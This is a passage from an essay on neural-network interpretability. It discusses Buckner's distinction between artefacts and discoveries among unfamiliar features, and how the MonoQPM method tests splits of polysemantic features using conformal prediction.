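Stronger evidence of an undiscovered concept would begin with a feature that no description fits. Researchers would use it to predict something biologists did not know about a protein, and confirm the prediction in the laboratory. The glycosyltransferase group does not meet this standard.

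### Artefacts and discoveries

A feature that predicts well but matches no existing concept may still not be worth a new one. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) argues that people debating non-robust image features wrongly assumed that a pattern must be either noise or a real property of the object. He adds a third possibility, the artefact, which is useful for prediction but arises from the way an instrument processes its input. For example, a lens flare in a photograph reliably indicates where the sun is, but there is no bright ring in the sky, and the flare's shape depends on the lens as well as the light.

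It is a mistake to dismiss a feature just because people can't perceive it. Many animals have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in bird plumage that looks uniformly dark to most people. These contrasts may be essential to understanding the bird's mating display. Buckner notes that human perception developed because it helped our ancestors survive, so there is little reason to expect it to pick out the properties that best predict how proteins fold.

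He speculates that AlphaFold's success may depend on patterns of interaction spread across a whole protein, which could resemble the non-robust features of image classifiers. To decide whether such a pattern is an artefact, he proposes three approaches:

- Researchers could classify the unfamiliar features and trace each kind to the design choices that produce it, as they did with the checkerboard patterns that once spoiled computer-generated images.
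- They could check whether the same feature appears under many different methods. This works only if they know which parts of the method to vary.
- They could test whether the feature helps them control the thing they are studying. If a pattern in a protein told chemists how to produce a particular fold, it would probably not be an artefact.

Some of the evidence on image features can be read this way. Networks with different architectures learn the same non-robust features, which suggests that the features are not artefacts of one architecture. But Li and colleagues found that the features were far less useful under other training methods, so they may still be artefacts of training with labels. The third approach is also more demanding than ablation or steering, which change the network to show whether it uses a feature, because Buckner asks whether people can use the feature to change the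 world.

Whether a feature counts as an artefact or a discovery also depends on purpose. A photographer may try to remove lens flares that a film director would add deliberately. An artefact can be as useful as a discovery for predicting labels, so a feature called an artefact may still be a useful one that people fail to recognise. But calling it an artefact does weaken the case for expecting people to learn the concept.

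People may also have more access to unfamiliar image features than their first impressions suggest. Buckner describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone (2019) in which people saw images that look like nonsense but that networks classify with confidence. When asked to choose between labels and pick the one a computer would give, people did well above chance on most of the images. The experiments covered other kinds of adversarial image besides the faint alterations studied by Ilyas and colleagues, and people didn't have to come up with the labels themselves. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a feature is inaccessible to people because nobody notices it unprompted.

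### Testing a division without naming the parts

If some useful features match no human concept, a measure that rewards matches will undervalue them. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and proposes a test based on prediction instead. The paper starts with an image classifier called QPM, which typically describes each class using at most five features. A feature is either assigned to a class or not, with no weights in between, and this structure prevents superposition in the final features. Some features are still polysemantic. In a QPM trained on both bird and car photographs, for example, a single feature could serve both birds and cars.

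MonoQPM splits such features without naming the parts. For each image that activates a feature, it records which of the network's ReLU units are on. It reduces each record to a single number, clusters the numbers and treats each cluster as a separate concept. It then assigns each class to the relevant concept instead of the whole feature, so a car-related activation should no longer add to the score for a gull.

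To see whether the split was an improvement, the researchers used conformal prediction, in which a classifier gives a set of possible classes guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. A classifier that confuses fewer classes can give smaller sets with the same guarantee. On ImageNet, with the guarantee set at 88%, MonoQPM's sets were 66% of the size of QPM's. On the mixture of birds and cars, MonoQPM separated every feature shared between the two into bird concepts and car concepts.

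When Norrenbrock and colleagues used a simpler splitting method to vary the number of parts, predictions on the mixture were best at an average of about two parts per feature and got worse with further splitting. The improvement therefore seems to come from dividing the features in the right place rather than just from having more parts.

This gives researchers a way to check whether an opaque feature is a badly chosen mixture. If splitting it improves the predictions, the original division was probably wrong, and researchers can try to interpret the parts instead. If no split helps, the feature may be a single unfamiliar concept, though the researchers may also have missed the right split. MonoQPM has a very restricted final layer, and nobody has shown that the same test would work on the features of a large language model. The bird and car mixture is also an easy case, because people already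 know the distinction it relies on. A useful part with no human name would also pass the test, and researchers would still have to find out whether people could learn to recognise it.
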